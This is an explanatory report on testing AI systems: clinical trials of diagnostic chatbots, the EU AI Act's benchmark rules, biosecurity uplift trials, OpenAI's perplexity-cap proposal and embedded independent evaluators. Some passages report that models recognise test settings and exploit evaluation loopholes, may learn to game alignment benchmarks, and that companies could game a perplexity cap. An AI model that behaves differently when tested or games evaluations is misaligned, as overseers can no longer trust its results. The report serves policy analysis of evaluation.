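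Google's other study used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and checked the diagnoses more carefully. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot called AMIE interview 100 patients of a Boston clinic up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. Eight weeks after the appointment, they looked up the final diagnosis in each patient's records. It was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among the top three in 75%. Reviewers who didn't know who had written each treatment plan rated AMIE's plans about as appropriate and safe as those of the clinic's staff, but less practical and less cost-effective.

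A doctor watched every chat live, ready to stop it, and went over any errors with the patient afterwards. No chat met the criteria for stopping. But the study had no control group, and it didn't test whether a chatbot helps people choose between staying in bed and calling an ambulance, because the patients had already decided to seek care and clinic staff had screened out emergencies.

Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* covered the version published in The Lancet in October 2026, which included 98 patients. A doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and made the patient anxious. In another conversation, AMIE hallucinated. The researchers write that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, said the study can't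 show how safe the chatbot would be without a doctor supervising.

Neither Google study can show whether people make better decisions with a newer chatbot than without one. A Chinese trial might, although its chatbot also dates from 2025. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registry entry from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, lists an enrolment of 6,360, nearly five times the Oxford trial's. According to Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, the researchers assigned people at random to the Chinese LLM DeepSeek or to a search engine. They planned to compare participants' answers with their unaided first guesses, with DeepSeek alone and with doctors' decisions. Comparing answers with first guesses would show how much each tool improved on what people already knew,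 which the published figures from the Oxford trial do not. The trial finished in July 2025, but its results are not easy to find.

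## What the argument asks of regulators and AI companies

In his February 2026 statement in the University of Oxford's release, Mahdi said in general terms how developers and regulators should respond to their "wake-up call." "Just as we require clinical trials for new medications," he said, AI systems need rigorous testing with "diverse, real users" in high-stakes settings like healthcare.

The statement leaves most practical questions open. Its only example of a high-stakes setting is healthcare, and it doesn't specify a pass mark, who should run the tests or who should pay for them. It also doesn't say that chatbots must be tested before they are released. That demand is in the unsigned part of the press release, although Mahdi had said much the same in May 2025. A press quotation isn't the place to set out regulations, but these details would determine which chatbots pass.

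### What a trial of a chatbot would involve

Regulators approve a medicine for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults. A chatbot trial would also need a stated use, such as "helping adults at home decide whether to seek care". The researchers would need a comparison group and would have to choose which outcomes to measure before the trial, so that nobody could pick the flattering ones afterwards. The participants would have to resemble the eventual users, including people who are old, ill or bad at typing. Someone would also have to monitor the chatbot after release, because a harm that affects one user in 10,000 will probably not show up in a trial of 1,300.

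The Oxford trial comes fairly close to this, but its patients were fictional. It also couldn't have served as a condition for releasing chatbots like these, because the public was already using them.

Its results also show how much the verdict depends on the pass mark. If a chatbot has to improve on what people already do, the 2024 models failed, because their users did no better than the control group. If it only has to be about as good, they may have passed on helping users choose what to do, but probably failed on helping them name the condition. Drug researchers test against the weaker standard with non-inferiority trials, in which they state beforehand how much worse a new treatment may be than the existing one. A trial can't settle how much worse is acceptable when the mistake is staying in bed with a brain haemorrhage, because that is a value judgement.

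Drug companies generally fund the trials of their own products, and regulators examine the results. If AI evaluation followed medicine in this, AI companies would pay for the trials and might well run them too, so anyone who wants independent testers needs a separate argument for them.

### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

Developers replace their models every few months, whereas a drug stays the same molecule for decades. The Oxford trial used models released in April and May 2024. Its results appeared in February 2026, and by March OpenAI could reply that it had phased out the version in the study. If a regulator required a full trial of every model, either releases would be very slow or the results would describe products that were no longer available.

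Requiring a smaller trial for each update is an obvious compromise, but even that trial may have to be large. Suppose 44% of people choose the right action with the old version, and the developer has to show that the new one is no more than 5 percentage points worse. The regulator accepts a 2.5% chance of passing a version that is 5 points worse, and the developer wants an 80% chance of passing if the two are equally good. If each person works through one scenario, the trial needs about 1,550 people per group, or 3,100 in total, which is more than twice as many as in the Oxford trial. A company with millions of users could run a trial that size online, though a start-up might struggle.

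A general-purpose model also has no single use. People ask the same chatbot about chest pain, a divorce and a broken spreadsheet. Doctors sometimes prescribe a drug "off-label", for a use the regulator never approved, and nearly everything people do with a general chatbot would be off-label.

Unlike drugs, AI models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. This probably strengthens Mahdi's case for testing with people, since a conversation with a real user looks less like a test than a list of exam questions does.

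Testing products instead of models would remove some of these difficulties. When a company launches a health chatbot, as OpenAI has done, it specifies a use, and a regulator can ask for a trial of that use. But this approach would miss general chatbots, even if more people asked them about symptoms, unless the regulator also looked at how people use them.

Staged release would help testing keep pace with updates. The developer gives the new version to a small random share of users and compares them with people still on the old one before switching everyone. Google's SymptomAI study shows that a company can randomise thousands of people inside an app, but only about 9% of its users supplied a diagnosis from a clinician. This illustrates a limitation of both staged release and monitoring after release, since a company can see the conversation but rarely learns whether the person went to hospital.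 Staged release is also an experiment on real patients, which in medicine normally requires their consent and the approval of an ethics committee.

### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

In its release on the benchmark review, the Oxford Internet Institute gave a legal reason to care about validity. It said the EU AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks". That quotation is probably a shortened version of a provision in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reads "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks".

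The description of the provision is also slightly inaccurate. Article 51 sets out which general-purpose models are classified as having "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", and benchmarks are one way to establish that. But the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the European Commission can also designate a model by its own decision. A model can therefore be classified as having systemic risk without anyone running a benchmark.

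Developers of these models must then evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

How valid a benchmark needs to be depends on which of these purposes it serves. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research centre, notes that the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. To apply that definition, a benchmark only has to rank models in roughly the right order, which even a flawed one can often do. The collection proposes combining many benchmarks by principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds a few underlying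 scales accounting for most of the differences between models' scores. This evens out the quirks of single benchmarks, but a fault that most of them share, such as contamination, would remain in the combined score.

The Act's explanatory notes set a higher standard. Recital 111, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says that benchmarks used for classification "should be strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and of the systemic risk that comes with them. In effect, this demands validity, and predicting risk is much harder than ranking models.

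Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, require companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The part of the Act closest to Mahdi's proposal doesn't apply yet. *Article 9*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires developers of high-risk systems to test them before release, against measures and thresholds set in advance and suited to the system's intended purpose. Like a clinical trial, this involves a stated use and outcomes fixed in advance. But testing in real-world conditions is optional, and the article doesn't require a comparison group. A recent amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed these rules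 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### The checklist in a regulator's hands

The Oxford Internet Institute offers the review's Construct Validity Checklist to regulators as well as researchers, to use before relying on a benchmark's results. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 490 of 500 dangerous requests, as evidence that the model is safe to release. The result is statistically quite precise, with a 95% interval from about 97% to 99%, but a regulator using the checklist would have questions about more than its precision.

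| What the checklist covers | What the regulator could ask the developer |
|---|---|
| Definition | Which requests count as dangerous, and who decided? |
| Confounders | Does the model also refuse harmless requests that mention the same topics? |
| Sampling | Do the 500 include other languages, long conversations and repeated attempts? |
| Contamination | Did the developer train the model on these requests or close relatives of them? |
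| Error analysis | Are the ten failures trivial, or do they all give away the same dangerous method? |
| Justification | Why would refusals in this test predict refusals to a determined user? |

The last question is the most likely to expose a weak safety claim. If the developer can't answer it, the regulator can still accept the narrower claim that the model refuses simple requests of this kind, and ask for other evidence about determined users.

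The checklist would work badly as a pass-or-fail test. The review's experts agreed little more often than chance on whether a paper had defined the phenomenon it was measuring, so two inspectors could easily reach opposite verdicts on the same benchmark. A regulator could have two people assess each benchmark separately and require the developer to respond to any disagreements between them. Because the developer supplies many of the answers, someone with access to the training data would also have to check its claims about contamination. Even a benchmark that does well on every item may measure only the model by itself, as a medical exam does.

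### A user trial on a safety question

In biosecurity, as in health advice, a safety claim depends on what people do with a model. LLMs do well on biology benchmarks, which has led to fears that they could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial on this question with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The two groups started with similarly little experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the core set of tasks.

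A finding of no significant difference doesn't show that there is no difference. With 153 people in two equal groups, if about half completed the task, the 95% interval around a difference of zero would extend roughly 16 percentage points either way. If only 5% completed it, the interval would extend about 7 points either way, so the trial couldn't rule out that AI help more than doubles the success rate. A small increase in the number of people able to make a weapon could matter a great deal.

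The result is still useful evidence against the idea that a model's high score on a biology benchmark is enough to show that it will greatly help novices in the lab. It can't show that later models are safe, or that the 2025 models were no help to people with some training.

A different study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found a large effect on biology tasks done at a computer. Novices' accuracy was about 5% with ordinary internet access and over 17% with LLM access. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure seems to be a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. The LLM didn't help on one benchmark that asks for long answers about virology. The two studies differ in more than the setting, so the difficulty of lab work may not explain the whole contrast. But a regulator who saw only the computer tasks would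 probably overestimate how much the models helped in the lab.

Null results also give some companies a reason to run weak trials. A small trial will probably find nothing, so a company that wants to prove its health chatbot works needs a good, large one. But finding nothing helps a company that wants to show its model isn't dangerous, so it benefits from a small, sloppy trial. A regulator could deal with this by naming the largest harmful effect it would tolerate and requiring a trial big enough to exclude it. Some companies have already put the burden of proof on themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

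### Perplexity as a limit on AI progress

In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a different sort of measure for governing AI. The dispute that followed, which Mahdi isn't part of, is about whether a score can support the decision people want to base on it.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), where the model gave the i-th token a probability of p_i,

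loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p_i, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest and best possible score. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These figures are below 1, so they must be losses, which are the logarithms of perplexities.

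Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and to stay within each limit until they can understand and monitor their models better. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". In their post, Altman and Brockman don't specify the first limit or who would check compliance.

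Real evidence supports the measure. As the loss fell, OpenAI's models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and then to results on open mathematical problems. But the loss describes only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the later training that teaches it to solve problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same loss, although they are almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives another pair, GPT-4o and o3, with similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

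Ivanov estimated the size of the problem in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true at the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

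Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to Lorica's summary, one drawback is that such a limit would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning (training by reward), which has alignment problems of its own.

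A limit also changes how companies might cheat, because they usually want high benchmark scores but under a cap would want their models to look worse at predicting text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. Auditors would catch that trick, but subtler ones could be hard to tell from ordinary design choices. Comparing different companies' models is difficult even when everyone is honest, because the models split text into tokens differently and train on different data.

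Pachocki concedes several of these points in the essay, including that perplexity does not capture the effects of later training, and the proposal never relied on perplexity alone. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal if a reasonable third party adjudicates, because a crude limit that companies can improve later seems better to them than none. That is a sensible reply to Kaplan. The EU already uses the amount of computation similarly, as a rough trigger for closer scrutiny. Deciding when companies may exceed a limit is harder, and perplexity does not help with that. The decision depends on whether people can still monitor what the models do, which is a separate phenomenon and needs its own valid test.

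### A valid test and an independent tester

Third parties are also getting a bigger role inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

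Independent evaluation addresses the worry that a company might hide or soften bad results, whereas Mahdi worries about whether the tests are valid. An independent evaluator who runs a poor test will honestly report a number that means little, and a company can run a valid test on itself. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, makes a related objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She values outside auditing but worries that talk of it puts "the cart before the horse", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it's hard to tell whether training just taught it to game the benchmark.

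*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also treats the two problems separately. It lists independent verification of safety claims and safety evidence before release as separate gaps in regulation. Another gap it lists is the lack of legal powers to access models, powers that the EU's AI Office now has.

Access to a company's internal data can improve the validity of an evaluation. Outsiders usually have to infer contamination from suspicious patterns in the scores, while an evaluator inside the company may be able to search the training data for the test questions. An inside evaluator may also be able to examine the unpublished company tests that the Oxford review couldn't cover.
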